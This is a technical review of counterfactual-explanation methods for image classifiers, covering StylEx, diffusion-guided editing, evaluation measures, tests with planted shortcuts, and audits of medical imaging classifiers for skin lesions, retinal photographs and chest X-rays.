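*Explaining in Style* separates the factors differently. Its method, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN in which each internal "style" coordinate often controls one visible property. StylEx adds an encoder, so that it can edit real photographs, and gives the generator the classifier's output for the original image. The networks train together on a sum of losses. One rewards realism, and others penalize differences between the original and rebuilt images in their pixels, their appearance to a vision network and their latent codes. The classifier-consistency loss penalizes differences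 between the classifier's outputs for the original image *x* and the rebuilt image *x*′, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. If the classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of "dog" and its reconstruction only 60%, the penalty is about 0.31, even if the two pictures look the same. This loss trains the generator to preserve details that affect the classifier's output.

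After training, a procedure called AttFind ranks the style coordinates:

1. It takes many images that the classifier does not assign to the target class, shifts one coordinate at a time in each direction, and records the change in the target score.
2. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
3. It sets aside the images whose score that shift raised by more than a threshold, since the coordinate already accounts for them.
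4. It repeats the process on the remaining images until none are left or it has found enough coordinates.

For a single photograph, StylEx can show the strongest coordinates separately. If none of them flips the prediction alone, it adds the most effective remaining coordinate at each step until the prediction flips. For a cat-and-dog classifier, the leading coordinates changed features such as eye shape, an open mouth, and pointed or dropped ears. StylEx ranks coordinates by their measured effect on the classifier's score, but people name them by looking at the images. The researchers also applied StylEx to faces, diseased leaves and retinal photographs. They stress that it explains what a classifier has learned, which may include biases in its training data.

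### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier

Diffusion models now dominate this work because they produce better images than autoencoders and train more stably than GANs. They learn to undo noise. Adding noise to an image *x* up to step *t* gives

*z*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x* + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as *t* grows. A network learns to estimate the noise, and repeated small denoising steps turn pure noise into a new image. To edit an existing image, a program adds only part of the noise, enough to erase some details but not the overall layout. The network then fills the details back in while the classifier pushes it towards the target class.

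Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, write out the guided step. From the current noisy image, the network predicts a mean μ(*z*ₜ) and a variance Σ(*z*ₜ) for the slightly cleaner one. Guidance shifts the mean:

*z*ₜ₋₁ = μ(*z*ₜ) − Σ(*z*ₜ) · ∇*L* + √Σ(*z*ₜ) · η

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of a loss that is low when the classifier predicts the target, and η is fresh random noise. Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one pixel with a variance of 0.01, and the gradient is −8, so brightening the pixel lowers the loss. The mean moves to 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58, and the step then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier has less influence where the predicted variance is smaller.

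The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give it as

∇ log *p*(*z*ₜ | *y*′) = ∇ log *p*(*z*ₜ) + ∇ log *p*(*y*′ | *z*ₜ)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, the direction towards more realistic images. The second term, the direction that makes the target class more probable, has to come from a classifier.

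This classifier must classify a *noisy* image, but the one being explained has usually been trained only on clean ones. Its gradient on a noisy face may therefore mostly reflect its response to the noise rather than to the mouth. Another classifier could be trained on noisy images, but the edit would then follow that classifier's sensitivities. The main methods differ largely in how they give the original classifier a clean image.

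At each step, DiME (Jeanneret et al., 2022) runs the diffusion model all the way to a clean image, computes the loss on that image, and divides the gradient by √ᾱₜ to use it on the noisy image. The loss combines the classification loss with two penalties for departing from the original image. Starting from step 60, DiME runs 60 denoising steps, then 59, and so on, for a total of about 1,800 per explanation.

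FastDiME avoids the inner runs by solving the noise equation for *x*, with the network's estimate ε̂ in place of the true noise:

*x̂* = (*z*ₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Estimating the clean image from a noisy one this way takes only one pass, but the result is blurry because it approximates the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one. ACE (2023) instead starts with an adversarial attack, uses a diffusion model to make the perturbation more meaningful, and then confines the edit to the regions that changed most.

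On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Guo and colleagues found that DiME changed the classifier's answer about smiling in 97.2% of cases. When they switched to one-step estimates and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 55.2%. Multiplying the guidance by eight raised it to 100% but produced visible artefacts. Their method, MaskDiME, keeps the strong guidance but restricts where it acts. At each step it finds the pixels with the largest classifier gradients (the top 5% for smiles) and lets the noisy image change only there and in a narrow margin around them. A smaller mask determines which changes reach the clean estimate, and the original image fills in the rest. MaskDiME runs over 30 times faster than DiME. Because the mask forces the edit to be local, a local edit is not evidence that the classifier uses only a small region.

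*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits a mixture of 60% image and 40% noise, staying at that noise level instead of descending through several. At higher noise, edits spread over the whole picture, and at lower noise little can change. A separate network, trained to predict a clean image in one pass, converts the mixture into an image for the classifier, whose gradient then updates the noisy version. This repeats at most 15 times and stops once the target probability reaches 85%. With 20% noise, only 87.3% of smile edits on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of faces, changed the prediction. Noise of 60% or more kept the success rate of the 40% setting but altered more of the face.

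Oueslati and colleagues edit images using a denoising network with a layer that predicts named attributes such as "smiling" or "young", which a user can switch on or off. The network estimates the noise with and without the switched attribute, then exaggerates the difference. A classifier's gradient selects the region to edit. Everywhere else, the method uses the exact noise estimate that leads back to the original image. The classifier thus helps determine where the edit goes, but its content comes from the concept layer. On CelebA smiles, 97.9% of these edits flipped an external classifier's prediction, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method, and the average pixel change was 31% smaller.

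The two methods differed on a harder task, adding a beard to women's faces. L-DVCE flipped the classifier's prediction in 74.8% of cases and the concept method in 1.3%, because bearded women are rare in the data and the concept method's generator suppressed the edit. Oueslati and colleagues count this as an advantage for plausibility. But L-DVCE's results show that the classifier responds to a beard drawn on a woman's face, which the concept method's more plausible images would not have revealed.

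### Measuring the edits

These comparisons use a few measures. The flip rate is the share of edited images that receive the target prediction. Closeness is measured by how little the edit differs from the original, either in pixels or in the values that a vision network computes from them. For faces, researchers also check whether a recognition network still identifies the same person. Sparsity is usually measured by the average number of labelled attributes that change, such as hair colour or glasses, and fewer is better.

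The standard measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A vision network turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the average and spread of these features in the edited images with those in a set of real images. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike. Some studies also measure output transition, which rises as the classifier's output shifts more strongly towards the target.

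The results that Zeng and colleagues report for CelebA smiles allow a comparison across four years of methods:

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Attributes changed | Output transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| ACE (L1 version) | 97.6% | 1.27 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 3.12 | 0.45 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

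FiRe's weaker output transition need not be a fault, since a minimal edit should only just cross the decision boundary. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to early stopping. On CelebA-HQ, turning off early stopping raised FiRe's output transition from 0.62 to 0.66, about halfway to MaskDiME's 0.69. On chest X-rays, where the task was to remove a pacemaker that the classifier used as a shortcut, both methods flipped every prediction, and FiRe had the lower FID, at 17.4 against MaskDiME's 22.0.

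Faces are also a fairly easy test. When Guo and colleagues tested edits between sorrel horses and zebras on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, MaskDiME flipped 99.7% of predictions, FastDiME flipped 14%, and DiME flipped none. RCSB, a slower method, flipped 94.7% and produced much more realistic images, with an FID of 8.0 compared with MaskDiME's 32.5 (lower is better).

An edit that leaves 95% of a photograph untouched gets a good (low) FID largely because most of the result is the original photograph. A stricter version splits the data, edits one half and compares the result with the other half. For MaskDiME's smiles on CelebA-HQ, this raises the FID from 2.51 to 18.1, although part of the increase comes from using fewer images. None of these measures tests whether the prediction flipped for a reason that a person would recognise.

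In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) use a stricter version of the flip rate. They train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the original, and count an edit only if it changes the prediction of both. They tested this on a hair-colour classifier trained on faces in which being blond matched gender 98% of the time. The edits that passed were 20% of DiME's, 26.5% of ACE's, 12% of FastDiME's and 92% of SCE's.

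Their own method reached 42% and produces about 12 images a second, while DiME takes more than a minute for one. It uses no image gradients. It represents each photograph by its embedding *z* from a large pretrained vision model and approximates the classifier by a linear score *w*·*z*. It then moves *z* along a chosen direction *v* by −2(*w*·*z*)/(*w*·*v*), which negates the score, and a diffusion model generates an image from the result.

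The second classifier, which Bender and Morik call an oracle, learned from the first. A perturbation that exploits the first classifier's particular weights will probably fail on the second, but an edit that exploits a shortcut they share will still work. If both classifiers use gender to predict hair colour, for example, an edit that changes only gender passes the test. The stricter rate is therefore good evidence against weight-specific perturbations, but it doesn't establish that the hair has changed.

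### Realistic images that still fool the classifier

A generator rules out many adversarial edits because they look unreal. But any imperfect classifier also mislabels some genuine photographs, and a search through the generator can find a realistic, mislabeled image like these if one lies near the original. For example, the search might slightly change a cat's fur and lighting so that the classifier labels the image "dog", though any person would still see an ordinary photograph of a cat. Zaher and colleagues call this an on-manifold adversarial example, where the manifold is the set of realistic images.

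More capable generators can make the problem worse because they offer finer control. Suppose a generator has 500 latent coordinates, and an imperceptible step in each changes the classifier's score by 0.002. Taking each step in the direction that moves the score toward the target class changes it by 1 in total. Small pixel changes add up in the same way, but with the generator every intermediate image is realistic.

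Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, the method that Zaher and colleagues propose, combines their distance, measured inside an attack-resistant vision network, with a different route. It represents an edit as a path of latent codes *z*₀, *z*₁, …, *z*_T, usually with ten steps, and passes the image at each point through that network. With *h*ₖ for the values in layer *k* of that network, the cost of the path is

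*E* = (*T*/2) · Σᵢ Σₖ *w*ₖ · ‖*h*ₖ(*g*(*z*ᵢ₊₁)) − *h*ₖ(*g*(*z*ᵢ))‖²

where *w*ₖ corrects for the size of each layer. Because the cost squares each difference, the cheapest path changes the image gradually. It approximates a geodesic, the shortest route under a distance that varies from place to place.

To turn a cat into a dog, the method encodes the cat and a real photograph of a dog and draws a straight line between their codes. For 200 steps it keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the path between them to lower *E*. For another 300 it also lets the dog's end move and minimises *E* plus λ times the classification loss. Every 50 of these steps, it multiplies λ by five and resets the dog's end to the point on the path nearest the cat that the classifier still labels "dog". The search thus starts at a real dog and moves towards the boundary, whereas REVISE starts at the cat and stops at the first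 crossing it finds. The choice of starting dog matters fairly little. Edits made from 15 different dogs differed from one another about a fifth as much as random pairs of dogs do.

On a set of animal photographs, REVISE flipped 98% of predictions and the new method 95%, but REVISE's edits scored much worse on an FID computed with an adversarially robust network (50.1 against 9.1, where lower is better). Zaher and colleagues also checked whether each edit lay closer to real training images of the target class or to images of other classes. The average margin was −0.48 for REVISE, meaning its edits were closer on average to other classes, and 0.74 for the new method. An appendix gives the new method 0.42 in what appears to be the same configuration, still clearly better than the best competitor's 0.05.

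The networks used for evaluation were different from the one that defined the distance, but they had the same kind of training, so they probably give better scores to the same kind of edit. It is also unclear how much the distance itself protects against adversarial edits. Zaher and colleagues describe moving in adversarial directions as adding a lot of distance, but by the formula, a pattern that the robust network ignores adds almost none. Much of the protection may come from starting with a real member of the target class. All the competing methods started from the original image, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the distance.

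The method also depends on the robust network's training data. The network in these experiments was trained on ImageNet, and Zaher and colleagues trust its distances most where the generator produces images similar to ImageNet's. For moles or X-rays, researchers would first have to test whether distances from a network trained on everyday photographs reflect the differences that matter to a doctor.

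## Separating the classifier's sensitivity from what the generator adds

Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia from a single feature, a letter that one hospital prints in the corner of its chest X-rays. Its score is *m* − 0.5, where *m* is the brightness of the letter on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is zero. The score ignores the whitish haze that pneumonia causes in the lungs. Most of the pneumonia patients in the training data came from that hospital, so bright letters and hazy lungs usually occur together. A generator trained on the same images has learned a latent factor that changes both. Increasing this factor by one unit brightens the letter by 0.5 and the haze by 0.8.

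For example, an X-ray with a letter at 0.2 and haze at 0.2 scores −0.3, so the letter has to brighten by 0.3 to flip the prediction. The search does this by raising the latent factor by 0.6, which also adds 0.48 of haze. The edited image looks like an X-ray of a real patient with pneumonia. A radiologist sees a lung turn white and a small letter brighten slightly, and will probably conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* cites a similar case, in which a network based its pneumonia predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays.

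This edit is plausible because it looks like real data, but most of the visible change didn't affect the score, so the edit is not faithful.

A generator can also mislead when it can't draw a feature the classifier uses. Suppose the score is *m* + 0.4*o* − 0.5, where *m* is the brightness of the letter and *o* is the haze, and an X-ray has *m* = 0.3 and *o* = 0.2. Brightening the letter by 0.12 would flip the prediction. But if the generator's training images had their corners cropped off, it can't draw the letter, and the search adds 0.3 of haze instead. That edit also flips the prediction, but it leaves out the letter, to which the score is two and a half times as sensitive as it is to haze. Similarly, a generator that can't draw fine grain hides the classifier's sensitivity to grain.

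### Plausibility against faithfulness

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7 for a network that classifies digits with over 90% accuracy. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original, a method designed to reduce the classifier's uncertainty produced something like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced a fairly convincing 7. The network assigned all three a very high probability of being a 7, so the flip alone doesn't show which edit best describes the network. They object that REVISE relies on its autoencoder, rather than the classifier, to learn what a 7 looks like. Its explanation can therefore look good even when the classifier has learned this badly.

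They call a counterfactual plausible if it follows *p*(*x* | *y*′), the true distribution of cases in the target class, and faithful if it follows *p*_θ(*x* | *y*′), the distribution implied by the classifier's weights θ. To obtain the second distribution, they give each case an energy equal to minus the classifier's logit for the target class (the raw class score before conversion to a probability). Cases with low energy are likely under *p*_θ. To sample such cases, a program starts from random inputs and repeatedly steps towards lower energy with a little noise. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real training cases in the target class.

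ECCCo needs no generator. It adds two penalties to the usual objective of loss plus distance. The first is the energy of the edited case. The second applies when the classifier is unsure, which ECCCo measures by using held-out data to work out how many labels remain credible for the case.

On a housing dataset with an ensemble of ordinary networks, ECCCo had lower unfaithfulness than REVISE (3.69 against 3.96) but much higher implausibility (1.94 against 0.58). With an ensemble also trained to model the data, a variant of ECCCo that searches along the data's main directions of variation scored 1.28 for unfaithfulness and 0.60 for implausibility, while REVISE scored 1.39 and 0.59. Faithfulness and plausibility therefore conflict less when the classifier has learned what realistic cases look like. For a simple network on digits, the unfaithfulness scores were nearly the same (0.243 against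 0.248).

The measure favours ECCCo, which directly minimises the energy that determines where the samples fall. The definition also depends on energies that can change without affecting the classifier's predictions. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the energies but not the probabilities. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 7 and 5. Two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every input can therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. The definition doesn't rule out the misleading X-ray either. If a classifier uses only the letter, its energy doesn't depend on haze, so an edit with any amount of haze can fit its distribution equally well. Only the distance penalty discourages the extra haze. Altmeyer and colleagues measure whether an edit fits what the classifier has learned about a class, not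 whether each displayed change moved the score.

An early draft of Altmeyer's *ECCCos from the Black Box* notes that dependence on a generator need not be a problem when the aim is recourse (helping a person get a better decision). Even then, the generator has to be good enough. With a poorly trained autoencoder, REVISE failed to turn an 8 into a believable 3.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, seek faithfulness by working with the classifier's internal features. The last layer of a typical network computes a linear score from these features, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the features straight across the boundary to the mirror image of their starting point, where the probabilities of the two classes are swapped. The formula is essentially the one for a linear classifier, applied to internal features.

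But internal features can't be viewed directly, so a decoder has to turn them back into a picture, and what the picture shows again depends partly on the decoder. Chowdhury and colleagues train the decoder to produce realistic images to which the classifier responds as intended. When they also rewarded closeness to the original image, the decoder learned to hide imperceptible noise in the picture. They replaced that reward with a requirement that relative distances between images roughly match those between their internal features.

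Chowdhury and colleagues also propose testing for hidden noise by blurring the edited image and classifying it again. On digits, 79% of edits from C3LT, an earlier generator-based method, kept the target label after blurring, compared with 99% for Mirror-CFE. The test is lenient, though. In both the clothing and blood cell datasets, 99% of their edits taken just after the prediction flips passed, yet they describe two of the three such clothing examples they show, and the blood cell example, as adversarial.

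Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using one black box to explain another, so they remove the trained generator. Given a scan classified as healthy, their method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. For that second scan, it already has a near-minimal set of pixels that is enough for the "diseased" prediction when everything else is masked, and whose removal reverses the prediction. It then takes a small rectangle in the first scan and shifts its pixels step by step towards the brightness values in that set. If the prediction doesn't flip, it enlarges the rectangle. The result is the same on every run, and a clinician can choose where the rectangle goes.

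The method flipped 85% of 560 brain scan slices within a perceptual distance of 0.25, and 67% of 277 skin images within a looser limit of 0.48. It did better than a GAN and a diffusion model at small distances, but both did better than it on skin images when larger changes were allowed. The GAN's edited images also resembled one another far more than the originals did, which suggests that the GAN had learned one generic transformation.

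These methods are judged on whether they flip the prediction while staying close to the original, and an invisible adversarial pattern would do that better than any of them. Kelly and colleagues accept that their edits may not look like disease because they want to audit the classifier, and they hope to expose faults such as a harmless patch making it predict a tumour. That is a good reason to leave out the generator, but the edit still depends on the choice of reference scan, masking value and rectangle. They have also not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

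### Leaving out the classifier

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) instead drop the classifier and keep the generator, because they worry that a classifier's shortcuts distort the edits it guides. Their system receives two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and splits each scan's latent code into a common part and a salient part. During training, one network uses the common part to predict which set a scan came from, and others use it to predict the salient part. The system learns to split the code so that these predictions fail. Swapping the salient parts of two scans, one from each set, then adds a tumour to one and removes it from the other.

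A separately trained classifier gave the intended label to 95.3% of the scans with added tumours and 91.4% of those with tumours removed. The edits are therefore convincing, but they would be the same whichever classifier we wanted to explain. In the X-ray example, both the letter and the haze differ between the two groups, so a swap would probably change both. A classifier that uses only the letter would get the same pictures as one that uses only the haze. These pictures show how two datasets differ, including any bias in how they were collected. He and Gori acknowledge that without strong assumptions the method is not identifiable, meaning that the data don't determine a unique split, and that it cannot discover causes.

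### Tests with a planted answer

These disputes are hard to settle on ordinary data because nobody knows for certain which features a network uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut feature in the training images, confirming that the classifier has learned it, and checking whether the counterfactuals reveal it.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested their Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. SCE edits images through a diffusion model, but takes its gradients from a second network trained as a smoothed copy of the classifier. It uses the original classifier only to check whether the prediction has flipped. At every step it restores regions that have barely changed, which keeps the edit sparse. Once it has found one counterfactual, it blocks the changes it used and searches for another.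 For a classifier of blond hair, one edit changed the hair colour and another changed male or female features, revealing a shortcut that a single edit could have missed.

The planted shortcuts were a copyright tag that accompanied smiles, the hospital that supplied a tissue sample, and the brightness of the background behind a small square, where the correct feature was the brightness of the square itself. Bender and colleagues then used the counterfactuals to repair the classifiers. A simulated expert, who knew the right answers, inspected each edited image. If the edit had changed the prediction but not the true class, they added the image to the training data with its original label. After retraining, they measured the share of the classifier's errors that the repair had removed on test images without the planted correlation. Going from 50% to 85% accuracy, for example, removes 70% of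 the errors.

| Planted shortcut | Classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Copyright tag | Vision transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Background brightness | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Hospital | ResNet-18 | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

All four methods constrain their edits with a diffusion model, so these differences come from how they search. Comparing the methods by flip rate would have given different results. On the face images with a copyright tag, DiME flipped 88.5% of the ResNet's predictions, yet its counterfactuals removed only 3% of the errors. On the squares, Bender and colleagues also compared how often edits changed the background with how often the classifier mainly relied on it. A score of 100 means the two match. SCE scored 103.9, ACE 36.7, FastDiME 7.4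 and DiME 0. DiME flipped nearly a third of these predictions without revealing the feature the classifier mainly relied on.

On the squares, removing the diffusion model from SCE cut the share of errors repaired from 93.4% to 32.8%. This is evidence for keeping generators, at least when someone has to look at the edits and recognise what is wrong. Without the smoothed copy, SCE flipped only 2% of predictions and repaired no errors. The copy is also a second model between the classifier and its explanation, so SCE edits won't reveal the fine-scale responses that the copy smooths away. Bender and colleagues regard these responses as spurious, but the original classifier still has them.

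The reproducibility study used SCE under harsher conditions. Most tests used only 800 training images. In one version of each dataset, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images, leaving eight exceptions per class. The diffusion model learned from the same biased images as the classifier, which is the situation most likely to make it link two features. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, started near chance. Retraining on the counterfactuals raised it from 51.3% to 79.6% for a planted watermark, from 51.1% to 94.5% for background brightness, and from 55.3% to 78.7% for the colour cast of a hospital's tissue slides. On images of ovarian follicles, where size was a naturally occurring shortcut, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 83.9%.

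These repairs depended on edits that changed the shortcut and left the true class alone. If an edit had strengthened the watermark and added a smile, the simulated expert would have agreed with the new label and discarded the image, and the shortcut would have stayed hidden, as it did from the radiologist. The gains therefore show that a generator trained on biased data can still change a shortcut without changing the true class, even with very few examples in which the two features appear apart. But in another version of the tissue data, where the shortcut was uneven in only one class, accuracy stayed at 75.4%. A failed repair could be due to the generator, the search, the expert or the retraining. The two studies share an author, Sidney Bender, so the second is not an independent replication.

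### Checks for an ordinary classifier

Even without a planted answer, an investigator can test each visible change separately. In the first X-ray example, the investigator would score four images: the original, one with only the haze added, one with only the letter brightened, and one with both changes. The scores are −0.3, −0.3, 0 and 0, so the haze had no effect. All four images are needed because some classifiers respond only when two features change together. Separating the changes is easy for a letter in a corner but much harder for a colour cast that covers the whole image. Cutting and pasting can also leave a seam that affects the score, so the investigator should paste an unaltered patch as a control.

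Opposing edits can expose changes that the generator makes regardless of the target. The investigator makes two separate edits from the same image, one to raise the score and one to lower it, as audits of skin-lesion classifiers have done. If the generator blurs every picture it rebuilds, both edits will be blurred, but the letter will brighten in one and fade in the other. But this comparison can't separate features that the generator changes together. Moving the X-ray's score up and down by 0.1 changes the haze by +0.16 and −0.16, so the haze appears to matter as much as the letter.

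Using a different generator can break such a tie. Suppose a second generator learned from hospitals where the letter has little to do with pneumonia, and its latent factor brightens the letter by 0.5 and the haze by only 0.05. The edit still has to brighten the letter by 0.3, but the added haze drops from 0.48 to 0.03. A large pretrained generator is one possible substitute. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) adapts SCE to use one without retraining it for each dataset, and confines later edits to regions that earlier edits did not change. Such a generator is less likely to have learned patterns specific to one hospital, though it may also be worse at drawing rare signs of disease. Agreement between two generators is weak evidence if both learned from similar images.

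The investigator can also keep the generator and change the classifier. For the X-rays, a suitable control is a classifier with a fixed mask over the lungs, so that its score cannot depend on haze there. If the same search still adds haze to the lungs when it edits images for this control, the haze comes from the generator, and haze in the original classifier's edits is not evidence that it uses the lungs. The original classifier might still use them. To find out, the investigator has to change only the haze and see whether the score changes.

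## Audits of medical image classifiers

Researchers audit a medical image classifier to find which features its predictions depend on across many patients, and whether doctors would accept those features as signs of disease. Counterfactual images can suggest features that nobody had thought to test. But someone has to look at the images and name what changed, such as "darker pigment" or "more hair", before anyone can change that feature alone and measure the effect on the score. A medical name also suggests that the feature is related to the disease, which needs evidence from patients.

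### Naming the changes in pictures of moles

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers of skin lesions. Two came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the same images. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier whose later version has European approval, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition. The researchers tested all five on images of melanoma and of harmless lesions that look like it. None performed satisfactorily on 282 images of Stanford clinic patients with a wide range of skin tones. The audit used versions available by 2023, so the results don't describe current products.

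They used a method called Progressive Exaggeration to train ten generators, one for each of five classifiers on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The other had 889 ordinary photographs. For each lesion, the generators produced one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists compared these versions with each other, so that flaws common to both would not mislead them.

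DeGrave and colleagues also changed how they train the generator. In the original method, the discriminator compares an edited image with real images that got the same score from the classifier. In the earlier pneumonia example, most real X-rays with high scores have hazy lungs, so the discriminator would detect an edit that only brightened the letter, and the generator would learn to add haze as well. The new discriminator compares edited images with real images of every score, so an X-ray with a bright letter and clear lungs only has to look like some real X-ray. But if bright letters almost never occur with clear lungs, the new discriminator can still detect that combination, and training can still push the generator to add haze. DeGrave and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that every feature that differs between the two versions matters to the classifier.

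These edits aren't minimal either. One term keeps each edit close to the original, and the researchers lowered its weight from the recommended 100 to 3 so that people could see the differences.

Before the comparison, the researchers removed edits that had not flipped the prediction and edits in which either dermatologist saw artefacts. They kept a lesion only if its edits passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The dermatologists did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version was malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had described 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list of attributes, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" counted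 as the same attribute. From then on, the dermatologists could pick from the list or add to it.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually appeared in the malignant version, which agrees with how dermatologists judge moles. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which its training data did not include. Several classifiers also responded to other accepted signs, such as irregular pigment networks and more colours.

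Many differences lay outside the lesion. Brown spots on the surrounding skin pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". More pronounced skin grooves went with benign predictions from Scanoma and ModelDerm. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference, and it consistently went with malignant predictions. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. We can't tell from the edits whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to lighting and camera settings, because a generator may change these together. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying because cameras are often designed to favour accurate colour in light skin, so a response to lighting could also disadvantage patients with dark skin.

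Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image of a pair looked more malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. Edits that make sense to a doctor are therefore weak evidence that a classifier performs well. How often the dermatologists noted a feature is also an imperfect measure of the classifier's sensitivity to it, because the count also depends on how many images the feature can appear in, how readily the generator draws it and how easily people see it. The dermatologists could miss a faint change that has a large effect on the score.

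### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

Changing one feature at a time would show whether it affects the score, but DeGrave and colleagues knew of no reliable way to do this for most of the features on the list. For example, editing software can't easily remove an irregular pigment network without altering the rest of the mole. Colour is easier to control. The dermatologists had often noted pinker skin in one version of a pair, and the tint frequently covered the whole image, as it might under a different lamp.

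The researchers therefore recoloured all 20,260 dermoscopic images by formula, without a generator. They converted each image to a colour system that stores lightness separately from two colour coordinates, shifted those two coordinates by 20 units, and converted the image back. They chose 20 because the change was visible but still plausible for a photograph. They repeated the shift in different directions around the colour circle to see how each classifier responded to each tint. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's, as the edited images had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop of that size could reverse the prediction for a lesion scoring slightly above the threshold.

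The colour-shift test is good evidence that tint affects these classifiers and in which direction. Colour was the only attribute tested separately, though DeGrave and colleagues take the result as support for their other attributes too. The shift recoloured the mole as well as the skin around it, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the surrounding skin. The result also confirms that the number of pairs in which dermatologists note a difference is a poor measure of sensitivity. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm.

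Some of the odder features might carry real information about melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that brown spots may reflect age or sun exposure, a risk factor, and that hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is. These remain hypotheses, and testing them would require patient data. The researchers see no similar medical justification for the response to lighting and colour balance, which they attribute to differences in how the images were taken or processed.

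### Eyeliner and X-ray exposure

Dermatologists have a list of accepted signs of melanoma, but no such list exists when a classifier predicts something that doctors don't normally look for in an image, such as low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) studied eight predictions, some familiar to doctors and some not, in chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the front of the eye. They used StylEx, which can edit one style coordinate at a time.

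In a preprint, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) describe how they chose the coordinates. For each classifier, they moved each coordinate up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and counted how often the prediction changed by more than 0.15. They adjusted the cutoff until about ten coordinates remained. Each of these strongly affects the prediction on its own, but need not flip it in any image. The researchers had already discarded 2,048 of the 5,952 coordinates because these tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes, so the experts never saw features that only those coordinates could draw, even if a classifier depended on them.

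The table gives some of the results. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Changes that raised the prediction | Experts' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spoke-shaped opacities in the lens | Known sign |
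| Front of eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Fainter surface vessels; thicker eyeliner | Known sign; probably confounding |
| Front of eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Opposite of earlier research; possibly the dataset |
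| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart; changed exposure | Known sign; possibly the type of X-ray |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones; lower collarbones | Cause unclear; probably confounding |

The familiar tasks served as controls. The method found lens spokes, a hallmark of one type of cataract, although nobody had specified them in advance. This makes its less expected findings more credible. The rest of the evidence varies in quality. Lang and colleagues meant to use only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but those for smoking and blood sugar reached only about 0.7.

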